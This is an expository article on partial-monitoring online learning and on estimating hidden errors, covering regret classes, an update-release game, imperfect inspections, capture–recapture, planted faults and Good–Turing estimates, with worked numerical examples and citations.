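Global observability can hold however small a detection probability is, as long as it is above zero. Suppose users discover a hidden flaw with probability p after its release and send a complaint that looks different from an alarm. The company can then score quiet as −c, an alarm as 1 and a complaint as (1 + (1 − p)c)/p. Averaged over whether the complaint arrives, these scores give the correct loss difference for all three outcomes. The complaint's score is 12.25 when p = 0.1 and about 1,250 when p = 0.001, so the estimates get noisier as p falls, but they remain unbiased. At p = 0 the formula divides by zero, and no other scores give the correct loss difference for all three outcomes.

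The result changes if a complaint looks just like an alarm. An alarm rate of 5 per cent could then mean that 5 per cent of updates have visible flaws, or, with p = 0.1, that 50 per cent have hidden ones. The company should release in the first case and withhold in the second, but its feedback is the same in both. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least T/8, even though every released flaw has at least a one-in-ten chance of causing an alarm. The √(T/p) regret bound for randomly missed errors doesn't apply, because it requires a single known detection probability for all errors. Regret depends on whether the company can work out the total harm from the reports, and it can't always do so just because each flaw has some chance of being reported.

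### Only four rates

Every finite partial-monitoring game belongs to one of four classes, depending on how fast its best achievable worst-case regret grows. The rates in the table ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

| Class | Condition | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is at least as good as all others for every outcome | 0 | The release game with c = 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | √T | The release game if every flaw sets off the alarm |
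| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | Setting a price |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | T | The release game with c > 0 |

Local observability is stricter than global observability. It requires that the learner can estimate the loss difference between any two neighbouring actions, meaning two actions that can each be the only best choice and that tie along a shared boundary. The estimate may use only feedback from those two actions and from others that are equally good whenever the two tie. The learner can then compare the two best candidates without playing a clearly worse action to get information. In a hard game it has to play worse actions from time to time, which increases the regret from order √T to order T^(2/3).

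The classification took about 17 years to prove. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer showed in 2001 that a learner either can keep its regret to order T^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor, or must have linear regret. In 2006, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that the 2001 algorithm achieves T^(2/3) and that some games allow nothing better. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, then classified nearly all games with two outcomes and named the four classes. Bartók and colleagues (2014) extended the classification to any finite number of outcomes. Their proof covered all games with random outcomes, but against an adversary it left out "degenerate" games, such as those with an action that can tie for best but is never the only best choice. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, completed the adversarial case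 and corrected errors in earlier proofs.

No finite game has a best regret rate between T^(2/3) and T. This gap depends on the number of outcomes being finite. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore, 2022) shows that with infinitely many outcomes, every exponent from ½ to 1 occurs in some game. A learner can face a technically learnable problem where regret grows as T^0.99, so a million rounds reduce the average regret by only about 13 per cent.

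The four classes also hold in a linear version of the theory, in which an unknown vector θ determines both losses and signals. Each action a has a vector φₐ that gives its loss or reward and a matrix Mₐ that gives its signal. The game is globally observable if every difference φₐ − φ_b lies in the span of the observation matrices. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) proves the classification for a fixed θ with noisy signals. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) lets an adversary change θ every round. It obtains the same √T and T^(2/3) regret rates, with constants that are easier to interpret, and a linear lower bound when global observability fails.

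Di Gennaro and colleagues give an example of a game that approaches hopelessness as a parameter ε shrinks to 0. After each action, the learner sees a mixture of that action's loss, with weight ε, and the average loss of all actions, with weight 1 − ε. The average is the same whichever action it plays, so subtracting one action's observation from another's and dividing by ε gives the difference between the two actions' losses. The game is therefore easy for every positive ε, although the constants get worse as ε shrinks. At ε = 0 the learner sees only the average, whichever action it plays, and the game is hopeless.

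Balagopalan and colleagues study learners that also see a context in each round, such as the text of an email. The rates still depend on T in the same way, and their algorithms achieve these rates for easy and hard games with quite general prediction models. Seeing a context doesn't make a hopeless game learnable, because the environment can always make the context uninformative.

### Losses that can be inferred

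A loss that the learner never sees isn't always a hidden error. Suppose, for example, that a seller can charge 1, 2 or 3, and each buyer has a secret maximum price of 1, 2 or 3. If the buyer would have paid more, the seller loses the difference. If the price is too high, the buyer doesn't buy and the seller loses 2. The seller sees only whether the buyer buys.

A seller never learns from a successful sale how much more the buyer would have paid, but can still find the best price by trying all three prices at random. Suppose 100 per cent of buyers accept a price of 1, 70 per cent accept 2 and 40 per cent accept 3. Then 30 per cent would pay at most 1, 30 per cent at most 2 and 40 per cent at most 3. The average loss is therefore 1.1 at a price of 1, 1.0 at 2 and 1.2 at 3, so the best price is 2.

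Bartók and colleagues show that pricing with any finite number of prices is globally observable. It is a hard game because the seller can compare neighbouring prices, such as 1 and 2, from sales at those two prices, but needs sales at other prices to compare 1 with 3. The release game has no equivalent of trying another price, since withholding an update produces no signal.

Balagopalan and colleagues describe a similar inference in a service that can give the user a cheap language model's answer or pay for an answer from a stronger one. If it gives the cheap model's answer, it gets no feedback on whether that answer was right. If it pays for the stronger model's answer, it can compare the two, and these comparisons are enough to estimate how often the cheap model errs on similar questions. The game is easy provided that the stronger model is always right, as Balagopalan and colleagues assume.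 If both models make the same mistake, their answers agree and the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

### Learning without knowing whether you were right

A learner can succeed even when nobody tells it whether its answers were right. For example, *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* describes "mistake-unknown" feedback, in which the learner gives an answer and then sees only one of several acceptable answers.

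Suppose the learner has a list of N candidate rules, each of which says which answers are acceptable, and one of them is correct. Joshi and colleagues, in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), study this kind of problem, and their method for the online case makes at most log₂ N mistakes. A short weighting argument gives the bound:

- Every candidate starts with weight 1. The learner gives the answer whose supporters, meaning the candidates that accept it, have the largest total weight.
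- After seeing an acceptable answer, the learner removes every candidate that rejects it. It then doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that rejects the learner's own answer.
- The total weight never rises. The supporters of the answer shown had no more weight than the supporters of the learner's answer, and the doubling adds at most the weight of the candidates that reject the learner's answer. Together these can't exceed the old total.
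- The correct rule always survives, and its weight doubles every time the learner is wrong. After m mistakes its weight is 2^m, which can't exceed the original total of N.

With 1,024 candidates, the learner makes at most ten mistakes, the same bound as for the halving algorithm, which receives feedback on every mistake. No feedback reveals which rounds the learner got wrong, but it still makes few mistakes because each acceptable answer rules out candidates.

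Low regret depends mostly on the assumption that one candidate is correct. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Partial Feedback Online Learning* that regret can be linear with only two candidates if the acceptable answers don't fit a fixed rule. For example, suppose the possible answers are 0 and 1, and a coin flip decides which one the learner sees after each round. In one world, 0 is always acceptable and 1 is acceptable only when the coin shows it. In the other, 1 is always acceptable and 0 only when the coin shows it. One fixed answer is always right in each world, but the learner sees only coin flips in both, so in one of them it makes at least T/4 mistakes on average over T rounds.

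The learner could distinguish these worlds if it knew whether its answer was right. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* shows how much feedback matters using an example with one question, three possible answers and three candidate rules, each accepting two of the answers. If no rule is perfect and the learner sees only one acceptable answer, its worst-case regret over T rounds is at least T/9. If it is also told whether its own answer was acceptable, it can keep its regret to order √(T log T). If it sees all the acceptable answers, its regret is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, however long it runs.

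The choice of which correct answer to show can also hide information, even if one of the candidate rules is perfect. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study learners that train on a random sample and then answer new questions. In one of their examples, nearly every candidate rule accepts answer 1 on all questions, together with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. The one exception accepts 2 and 3 on all questions and never accepts 1. If the learner can ask once whether 1 is correct, it can find a single answer that is correct on every later question. But if the training examples never use answer 1, the learner can't tell whether 1 is acceptable, so it can't safely give that answer. It also can't learn in general which of 2 and 3 is right for a new question.

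Even when such examples are enough for learning, the learner can need many of them. Hanneke and colleagues prove that when each question has up to ℓ correct answers, the number of examples needed for an error rate of ε can grow as 1/ε^ℓ, compared with roughly 1/ε if the learner sees all the correct answers. For ℓ = 3, halving the error rate can take eight times as many examples instead of about twice as many.

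### Objections to the linear bound

Linear regret is a worst-case result, and a company that releases everything has no regret if every update happens to be safe. But the bad cases in the proof are unusually simple, because every update is the same and nobody adapts to the company's choices. Lattimore shows more generally that random outcomes with fixed frequencies are enough to produce the worst-case rate in any game with finitely many actions.

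Averaging over the two worlds reduces the regret, but it still grows in proportion to T. Suppose the company believes there is a 1 per cent chance that every update has a hidden flaw and a 99 per cent chance that every update is safe. Its best choice is to release everything, which gives an expected regret of 0.01T. After a million quiet releases, it should still put the chance of hidden flaws at exactly 1 per cent, because the releases would have been quiet in both worlds. In a learnable game, this probability would move towards 0 or 1 and the average regret would approach zero.

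Prior knowledge is a better answer, because it can exclude one of the two worlds. Kirschner and colleagues illustrate this with a game that gives the learner no feedback. One action always has a reward of 0, and the other has a reward that depends on the unknown state of the world. If that reward can only be positive, the learner can choose the second action every time and have zero regret. If it can also be negative, the learner cannot find out which action is better. Similarly, if the software company knows that at most 10 per cent of its updates have hidden flaws, and sees visible flaws in 5 per cent, it can conclude that releasing is better, because the total is at most 15 per cent, below the threshold of 20.

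The knowledge has to come from outside the game's feedback, which is equally consistent with both worlds. It could come from a mathematical proof about the software or from tests under other conditions. A fixed detection probability is also prior knowledge of this kind, because an adversary that could decide which hidden flaws users discover could choose that they discover none. So this objection doesn't refute the theorem, but it changes the question to how well someone can justify the assumption that excludes the bad world.

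Unnoticed harm is still harm, contrary to a third objection. The company may not notice corrupted files, but their owners still lose them. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer mention a factory that can test an item only by destroying it and can't rely on complaints from customers. A customer who gets a defective item is harmed even if the factory never hears about it.

If a hidden flaw harms nobody, the loss matrix should assign a loss of 0 to releasing the update and c to withholding it, just as for a safe update. The loss difference then becomes (−c, 1, −c). Its first and third entries are equal, so the game is globally observable, and in fact easy. The disagreement is therefore about the losses, and the theorem applies once they are settled. If the harm is only delayed, the feedback matrix is wrong instead, because a signal eventually arrives.

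### A weaker benchmark

For hopeless games, the economist Aldo Rustichini proposed a weaker standard in 1999. Ordinary regret compares the learner with someone who knows how often each outcome occurred. As Lattimore describes it, Rustichini's standard compares the learner with someone who knows only how often each signal occurs for each action. This person considers all the outcome frequencies that fit the signals and picks the action, or random mixture of actions, with the lowest worst-case loss.

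If no release reveals a flaw, the updates could be any mixture of safe ones and ones with hidden flaws. The best choice under Rustichini's benchmark is then to release with probability 0.2, which guarantees an average loss of 0.2. If visible flaws affect 40 per cent of updates, the best choice is to withhold every update, with a worst-case loss of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 per round.

A learner can approach this benchmark in any finite game. Rustichini proved that the average shortfall eventually disappears, and later researchers showed that the total shortfall needn't exceed order T^(2/3), which is the best general rate. But a learner can meet the benchmark and still do much worse than it could have done with better information. In the all-safe world, a company that releases a fifth of its updates has no regret by Rustichini's measure, although it loses 0.2 per round and could have lost nothing.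 In the all-hidden-flaw world, it can meet the benchmark while releasing a flawed update every five rounds for as long as it operates.

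## Errors that an inspection can reveal

The release game is hopeless because neither releasing nor withholding distinguishes a safe update from one with a hidden flaw. Suppose the company can inspect an update instead of releasing or withholding it. An inspection incurs a loss of 1 whatever it finds, and it shows whether the update was safe, had a visible flaw or had a hidden flaw.

This third action makes the game globally observable. Scoring a "safe" result as −c and either kind of flaw as 1 gives the loss difference between releasing and withholding for all three outcomes, so the company can ignore the signals from its other two actions. Inspecting is never the best action in itself, because the loss from withholding is at most 0.25. The game is therefore in the hard class, with regret of order T^(2/3).

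### Balancing inspections against wrong choices

Suppose first that every update has the same chance f of a flaw. The company inspects the first n updates, estimates f, and then releases or withholds all the rest. The inspections add at most n to its regret.

The estimate of f is off by at most 1/(2√n) on average. The company picks the wrong action only if its estimate falls on the wrong side of the 20 per cent threshold, in which case the error is at least as large as the distance from f to the threshold. A wrong choice costs 1 + c times that distance per round, so the expected cost over T rounds is at most (1 + c)T/(2√n). With c = 0.25 this is 0.625T/√n, or less than T/√n. Hence

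regret ≤ n + T/√n.

The two terms are equal at n = T^(2/3), where the bound is 2T^(2/3). For a million updates, that is 10,000 inspections and a regret of at most 20,000. With only 1,000 inspections, the second term rises to about 31,600, and with 100,000, the inspections add too much to the bound. For a billion updates, the company needs a million inspections, so the share it inspects drops from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

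Cohen and colleagues use the same calculation for K actions with random losses. Estimating every action's loss to within ε takes about K/ε² rounds. Playing the action with the lowest estimated loss afterwards adds at most about ε per round to the loss of the best action. Choosing ε = (K/T)^(1/3) balances the extra losses from these two phases and gives regret of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms.

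If a company does all its inspections at the start, an adversary can send safe updates during the inspections and flawed ones afterwards. The company can prevent this by inspecting each update with a small probability q. If it feeds the results to the exponential-weights algorithm, the earlier bound for randomly revealed answers applies with q as the detection probability. Regret is then at most qT + √(2T ln 2 / q). With q = 0.01 and a million updates, the bound is 10,000 for the inspections plus about 11,800 for the choices made between inspections. Balagopalan and colleagues use a similar rule when the learner also sees a context. Their algorithm usually plays the action that looks best, but picks an action at random in a small fraction of rounds.

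The exponent 2/3 can't be improved. Suppose no flaws are visible, and hidden flaws affect either 19 or 21 per cent of a million updates. Releasing is better by 0.0125 per update at 19 per cent, and withholding is better by the same amount at 21 per cent. Only inspections can distinguish these cases, and each adds about 0.8 more loss than releasing or withholding would. After 1,600 inspections, the estimated flaw rate has a standard error of one percentage point, and the company picks the wrong action about one time in six. Taking the wrong action for the whole run adds a loss of 12,500. More generally, if the flaw rate is about T^(−1/3) away from the threshold between releasing and withholding, it takes of order T^(2/3) inspections to find out which side it is on, and choosing wrongly for the whole run adds a loss of order T^(2/3).

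The first proof of this lower bound was for a game with the same structure, a version of label-efficient prediction. As Antos and colleagues describe it, asking for a label adds as much loss as a mistake, so the learner has no reason to ask except to gain information.

### The price of an inspection

A cheaper inspection can move the game into the easy class. If an inspection costs 0.1, it is the cheapest action whenever between 10 and 60 per cent of updates have flaws. The company can then compare releasing and withholding with inspecting, instead of comparing them directly with each other. Inspecting provides the evidence for both comparisons and is sometimes the best action anyway. The best achievable regret is then of order √T.

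The dividing line is a loss of 0.2 per inspection, the same loss that releasing and withholding each incur when they are equally good. For a spam filter that can ask the user, Balagopalan and colleagues put the line at half the loss from a mistake, because the filter errs half the time when an email is equally likely to be junk or not. Mitra and Gopalan make the same point about games in which one action reveals everything, although they note that such games generally have regret of order T^(2/3).

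Loss can be high even when regret is low. If 30 per cent of updates have flaws, a company that pays 0.1 to inspect each update has no regret, but it pays 100,000 over a million updates.

### Apple tasting and destructive tests

In apple tasting, the cautious action itself reveals the truth. An orchard can sell an apple or taste it, and an apple that somebody has tasted can't be sold. Antos and colleagues give these losses and signals:

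| | Rotten | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from selling | 1 | 0 |
| Loss from tasting | 0 | 1 |
| Signal after selling | nothing | nothing |
| Signal after tasting | rotten | healthy |

The best regret is of order √T. The release game would have the same structure if engineers examined every withheld update at no extra cost.

The regret is lower because an unnecessary test adds little loss when the two actions are nearly equal. Suppose releasing is better than withholding by 0.01 per update. The company needs roughly 10,000 observations to be fairly sure of this. If withheld updates reveal their flaws, the company loses only 0.01 per observation, or 100 in total. If it has to buy separate inspections at a price of 1, the same evidence costs about 8,000. In general, a gap of Δ takes about 1/Δ² observations to detect, so learning in apple tasting adds about 1/Δ to the regret. If Δ is below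 1/√T, the gap may never become clear, but even choosing wrongly in every round then adds no more than √T.

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) extended this to classes of rules and proved that if some rule is perfect, the lowest worst-case number of mistakes over T cases is constant, of order √T or linear in T. For example, a filter that must find one legitimate sender among unlimited spammers makes at most one mistake if it learns the truth about every email, but its worst case is of order √T if it learns the truth only about emails it lets through. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) let the learner choose the order of the cases and found a fourth possibility, in which the number of mistakes keeps growing but no faster than the logarithm of T.

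Piccolboni and Schindelhauer describe a factory with the same problem, where every test destroys the item. The goal is to avoid both delivering defective items and destroying working ones. When production runs well, almost every test wastes a good item, but with few tests, a breakdown goes unnoticed for a long time.

Suppose the factory tests one item in 100, and a breakdown makes one item in ten defective. The factory then makes an average of 100 defective items up to and including the first one it tests, and delivers the other 99. This is the M/p bound for a single correction, with p = 0.01, except that the factory sets p by deciding how often to test. If it could also scrap items without testing them, at a much lower cost than testing, the problem would again be the inspection game, with regret of order T^(2/3).

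*Randomized Confidence Bounds for Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (Heuillet, Ahmad and Durand, 2024) applies the idea to a classifier already in use. After each prediction, a monitor either checks the true answer or lets the prediction pass. A check incurs a loss of 1, and an error that passes incurs a loss of 1/τ, where τ is the highest error rate the operator will tolerate. Checking therefore has the lower expected loss exactly when the error rate is above τ. The monitor runs a separate game for each class the classifier can predict.

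In simulations with ten classes, an adaptive monitor identified the classes with excessive error rates about as well as one that used a fixed number of checks. When classes and errors were evenly spread, the adaptive monitor needed 15 per cent fewer checks if the highest tolerated error rate was 2.5 per cent, and 73 per cent fewer if it was 20 per cent. The simulated classifiers had overall error rates below 10 per cent, so most classes were probably far below the higher limit and easy to identify as acceptable. The simulations assumed that every check was correct.

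A learner can do well even without ever seeing the loss of the action it takes. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) describes a police officer who chooses one of K places to stand each day. The officer receives reports of crimes everywhere else, but can't tell whether standing in a place prevented a crime there. The officer's regret over T days is still at most 5√(T ln K), because each day the officer learns about all the other places without going to them.

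A small reduction in feedback can greatly increase regret. Suppose one of K actions reveals every loss and each of the others reveals its own. Alon and colleagues show that the best regret over T rounds is then of order √(KT), ignoring logarithms. If just one of those other actions stops revealing its own loss, the order rises to T^(2/3), because the learner can check that action only by playing the revealing one, which may have a high loss.

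### Inspections that miss flaws

Real inspections miss some flaws. Suppose an inspection finds an existing flaw with a known probability p (its hit rate) and never reports a flaw that isn't there. A clean report doesn't prove that an update is safe, but the company can still estimate the flaw rate by dividing the share of inspections that find a flaw by p. If 2 per cent of inspections find a flaw and p = 0.1, about 20 per cent of updates are flawed.

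Dividing by p also magnifies the random error. When p is small, the error in the estimated flaw rate after n inspections is of order 1/√(pn), about what pn perfect inspections would give. The regret bound becomes, up to constants,

n + T/√(pn),

and the two terms are equal at n = T^(2/3)/p^(1/3). Regret is therefore of order T^(2/3)/p^(1/3). A thousandfold drop in the hit rate multiplies the regret by ten. The table shows the number of inspections for a million updates, and how many flaws they find on average if a fifth of the updates have one.

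| Hit rate p | Inspections | Share of updates | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | about 21,500 | 2.2% | 431 |
| 0.01 | about 46,400 | 4.6% | 93 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 10% | 20 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.2 |

In the last row, p equals 1/T, and a company following the formula would inspect every update. It would then have nothing left to release, and it would most likely find no flaws.

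Comparing the all-safe world with the all-hidden-flaw world again shows that regret is linear when p = 1/T. Even if the company inspects all T updates in the flawed world, it finds nothing with probability (1 − 1/T)^T, or about 37 per cent, and its record is then the same as in the safe world. Let R be the expected number of releases in the safe world. The company's regret is at least c(T − R) in the safe world and at least 0.37R in the flawed world. With c = 0.25, one of these is at least about 0.15T, whatever the company does. The corresponding figure for p = 0 was 0.2T, so a hit rate of one in a million barely helps over a million updates.

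### Rare feedback and the horizon

Esposito, van der Hoeven and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Learning on the Edge*. In their model, playing action i reveals the loss of action j with a fixed probability that can differ for every pair. The learner doesn't know these probabilities in advance, and an adversary chooses the losses. In their example, the learner reads one sensor in a network of environmental sensors, and that sensor may also pass on readings from others, depending on the weather and the state of the batteries.

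In the theorem, a connection is too rare to be useful if its probability is below about K³/T, ignoring logarithms, where K is the number of actions. If some action's loss can't be observed through any connection above this threshold, every learner has linear regret in the worst case. Otherwise, the learner can achieve regret of order (δ/ε)^(1/3)T^(2/3) or better, where ε is the smallest probability among the connections it relies on and δ is the number of actions it must explore to cover the actions that are hard to observe. With a single inspection that reveals everything, δ = 1 and ε = p, which gives T^(2/3)/p^(1/3) again.

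The algorithm first plays every action to estimate how often each connection works. It then divides the remaining rounds into blocks and repeats one action throughout each block. A block of about 1/ε rounds, times a logarithmic factor, is long enough for every useful connection to work at least once, so the learner can treat each block as a single round with reliable feedback. With T = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.001, ignoring the logarithm, there are 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. Regret over 1,000 reliable rounds is of order 1,000^(2/3) = 100. Each represents 1,000 real rounds, so the total regret is of order 100,000, as in the table.

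The lower bound holds even if the learner knows all the probabilities and sees which connections worked in each round. This information doesn't help because the learner still waits 1/ε rounds on average for one observation.

The theorem shows how the threshold scales with T, but not its value in a run of realistic length. With the constants in Esposito and colleagues' proof, the upper bound for three actions applies only after about 80 billion rounds, even if every connection always works. For a run of a million rounds, the simple two-world calculation is more informative.

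The practical difference between rarely and never detecting an error therefore depends on the number of updates. Suppose an inspection has a hit rate of one in a million. Over a million updates, the company's regret is linear for practical purposes. Over a trillion updates, T^(2/3)/p^(1/3) is ten billion, or 1 per cent of the rounds, and average regret keeps falling as the run gets longer, whereas it never falls with a hit rate of zero. But if the company retires the product after a million updates, it won't benefit from the difference. At a hit rate of one in ten million, it would have a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing in those million updates, even if every update had a flaw and it inspected them all.

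### An unknown hit rate

In the model of Esposito and colleagues, misses are marked, so the learner can estimate how often they happen. When an inspection overlooks a flaw, the miss is silent, and if the company also doesn't know the hit rate, the game becomes hopeless again.

Suppose that no flaws are visible after release, and that 5 per cent of inspections find one. Two explanations fit this record equally well:

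| | 10% have flaws, half found | 50% have flaws, a tenth found |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections that find a flaw | 5% | 5% |
| Average loss from releasing | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average loss from withholding | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| Better action | release | withhold |

Every action produces the same signals with the same frequencies in both cases, so the company's expected number of releases, R, is also the same. Its regret is at least 0.125(T − R) if 10 per cent of updates have flaws and at least 0.375R if 50 per cent do. The larger of these bounds is smallest when they are equal, at R = T/4, so worst-case regret is at least 0.09375T, or 93,750 over a million updates.

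More inspections don't help. If the company assumes the wrong hit rate, they only make it more confident in the wrong flaw rate.

The test for global observability gives the same answer. An inspection would find some flaws and miss others, and it gives the same signal for a missed flaw as for a safe update, although the loss differences are 1 and −c. This is the original release game with "findable" in place of "visible". A known hit rate makes the game learnable only because it fixes the ratio of missed flaws to found ones, information the signals don't contain.

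The company doesn't always need to know the exact hit rate, p. If 5 per cent of inspections find a flaw, the flaw rate is 0.05/p, which is below the 20 per cent threshold exactly when p is above 25 per cent. The company can therefore release safely if it has good reason to believe its inspections find at least 30 per cent of flaws. If more than 20 per cent of inspections find a flaw, it should not release, whatever the hit rate, because the flaw rate can't be lower than the share of inspections that find one.

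Partial knowledge of the hit rate reduces the regret but doesn't make it sublinear. Suppose the company knows only that the hit rate is between 20 and 40 per cent. The flaw rate is then between 12.5 and 25 per cent, a range that still includes the threshold. Repeating the calculation for these two extremes gives a worst-case regret of at least 0.0375T, which is below 0.09375T but still proportional to T. To do better, the company needs separate evidence about the hit rate, for example from flaws that it plants on purpose.

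## What observed failures say about hidden ones

A measured hit rate averages over different kinds of error, so it can be high even if nobody ever detects some kinds. Suppose two products each start with 20 faults. Every fault causes an error about once per thousand rounds, and engineers permanently repair a fault the first time they see an error from it. They monitor one product evenly and see each error with probability 0.9. The other product has blind spots, so they see every error from 18 of the faults and none from the other two. In both products, they detect 90 per cent of faults on first appearance.

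The evenly monitored product makes about 22 mistakes in total (20/0.9). In the product with blind spots, the 18 visible faults cause one mistake each, but the other two cause about 2,000 unseen mistakes over a million rounds.

The engineers can't tell from the reports which product they have. The table shows the average number of new failures they see.

| Rounds | Evenly monitored | With blind spots |
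|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 2,001 to 3,000 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,001 to 4,000 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4,001 to 5,000 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| All later rounds | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Repairs remove the visible faults, so new failures become rarer whether or not there are invisible ones. The small differences between the columns are well within the random variation of a single run. The totals of 20 and 18 don't show whether invisible faults exist either, because nobody knows how many faults there were to begin with. As in the two-world argument, a product that had only the 18 visible faults would produce exactly the same reports as the one with blind spots.

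### Two independent reviewers

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and checking how many of a second catch have marks. The same method, capture–recapture, works for faults if two people search separately. Suppose Ana finds 30 faults, Ben finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. Ben found 12 of Ana's 30, so his hit rate on those was 40 per cent. If he also found 40 per cent of the faults that Ana missed, his 20 faults are 40 per cent of the total, which is therefore

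30 × 20 / 12 = 50.

Together they found 38 different faults, so about 12 remain. A common correction for small samples, due to Chapman, gives 49 instead of 50.

The overlap gives evidence about the hit rate, which the company with imperfect inspections lacked, but only for faults that somebody found. If there are 25 more faults that neither Ana nor Ben can see, the counts are still 30, 20 and 12, and the estimate is still 50. But the true total is 75, and 37 faults remain instead of 12. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) shows that, in general, the lists determine the total only if we assume some constraint that ties the unseen cases to the seen ones. Here that constraint is independence.

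The method can also be badly wrong when every fault can be found. Suppose there are 20 easy faults, each of which Ana finds with probability 90 per cent and Ben with probability 60 per cent, and 80 hard faults, each of which Ana finds with probability 15 per cent and Ben with probability 10 per cent. On average Ana finds 18 + 12 = 30, Ben finds 12 + 8 = 20, and they share 10.8 + 1.2 = 12. These are the same counts as before, but there are 100 faults instead of 50.

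One remedy is to estimate each kind of fault separately. In the example this gives 18 × 12 / 10.8 = 20 easy faults and 12 × 8 / 1.2 = 80 hard ones, which is correct, although an estimate based on one or two shared faults is very noisy. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops this idea, which requires that every kind of case has some chance of appearing on both lists. More reviewers also help, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four families of model for use with several lists. The choice among them depends on whether bugs differ in how easy they are to find and whether testers differ in skill. In the paper's worked example, six batches of reports contain 12 different bugs,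 and the estimator predicts 24.

Models that allow for differences in the chance of detection still have to guess how many cases are nearly impossible to find. In *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) therefore estimate only the number of cases whose chance of detection exceeds some threshold, and find this much more reliable than estimating the total.

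When two reviewers tend to notice the same faults, as they do whenever some faults are easier for everyone to spot, the estimate is too low on average and is therefore a lower bound on the total. It can also be too high, for example if Ana looks only for security problems and Ben only for confusing menus, or if someone fails to recognise that two reports describe the same fault. Overlooking three of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 50 to 67. From the start, the method has rarely been checked against a known total. The study that brought it to software applied it to 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026).

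### Planted errors

A team that plants faults can measure what share of them its testers find. If it plants 50, and testers who don't know which faults are planted find 20 of them along with 40 natural faults, they have found 40 per cent of the planted faults. If natural faults are equally easy to find, there are about 100 in total. If testers find natural faults at only half that rate, there are about 200.

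This is the separate evidence the company in the inspection game needed. Its inspections found a flaw in 5 per cent of updates, and releasing was the better choice only if the hit rate was above 25 per cent. Suppose it plants 100 flaws and the inspectors find 40. The hit rate for planted flaws is then probably between 30 and 50 per cent, so the company should release, provided real flaws are about as easy to find.

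Planting flaws can expose a blind spot that all the reviewers share, which comparing reviewers cannot do, but it only works for flaws that someone has thought of. If the company plants 30 flaws that slowly corrupt old files and the inspectors find none, it can be 95 per cent confident that their hit rate for this kind of flaw is below 10 per cent. Comparing two reviewers who both miss every such flaw would not show that they had missed anything.

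### Faults seen only once

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will reveal something new, and it needs no second reviewer or planted faults. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. The estimate is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of faults seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. If 12 of 1,000 reports concern faults reported only once, the chance that the next report concerns a new fault is about 1.2 per cent.

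We can see why by setting aside one report and checking whether its fault appears in the other n − 1. The fault is absent from them if and only if it was reported once. So f₁/n is the share of reports that would have revealed a new fault to someone who had read all the others.

The formula requires independent observations from a fixed source. Given these, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds however common or rare the faults are. With 95 per cent probability, the estimate is within 16 percentage points of the truth for 1,000 reports and within about half a point for a million. Guaranteeing an error below a tenth of a point at the same probability takes about 26 million reports. The bound overstates the error for most distributions, but it shows that a moderate number of reports can guarantee little about very rare events.

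A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of faults instead of the chance of meeting a new one. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives the estimate as S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), where S is the number of different faults seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. With S = 40, f₁ = 12 and f₂ = 5, the estimate is 51. The true number can be far higher, since thousands of extremely rare faults would barely change the counts.

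Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose f₁/n as an upper limit on the chance that a user meets a bug that testing missed. In their simulations with 20 equally common bugs and 50 encounters, the estimate averaged 8.1 per cent and the true chance averaged 7.7 per cent. But the estimate was too low in 43 per cent of the samples, so a company can't treat a single result as a safe upper limit.

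They also assume that many users will report a defect that many users meet, but acknowledge that real archives record only reports. This assumption fails for hidden errors. Suppose the engineers of the product with blind spots collect reports for a long time before repairing anything. They see each of the 18 visible faults many times and none exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although one error in ten comes from a fault they have never seen. If they repair each fault immediately, they see each visible fault exactly once and the estimate is 100 per cent. The method therefore makes sense only for a version of the product that does not change while the reports come in.

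### Tests of Good–Turing on real software

Software testers use Good–Turing in fuzzing, where they run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) counts the paths that inputs take through the program. An input that causes a new kind of crash also takes a new path, so the chance of a new path is an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of crash, even if testing has found no crashes. In the paper's example, the chance of a new path fell from 7 in a million after twelve hours to 0.8 in a million after a day.

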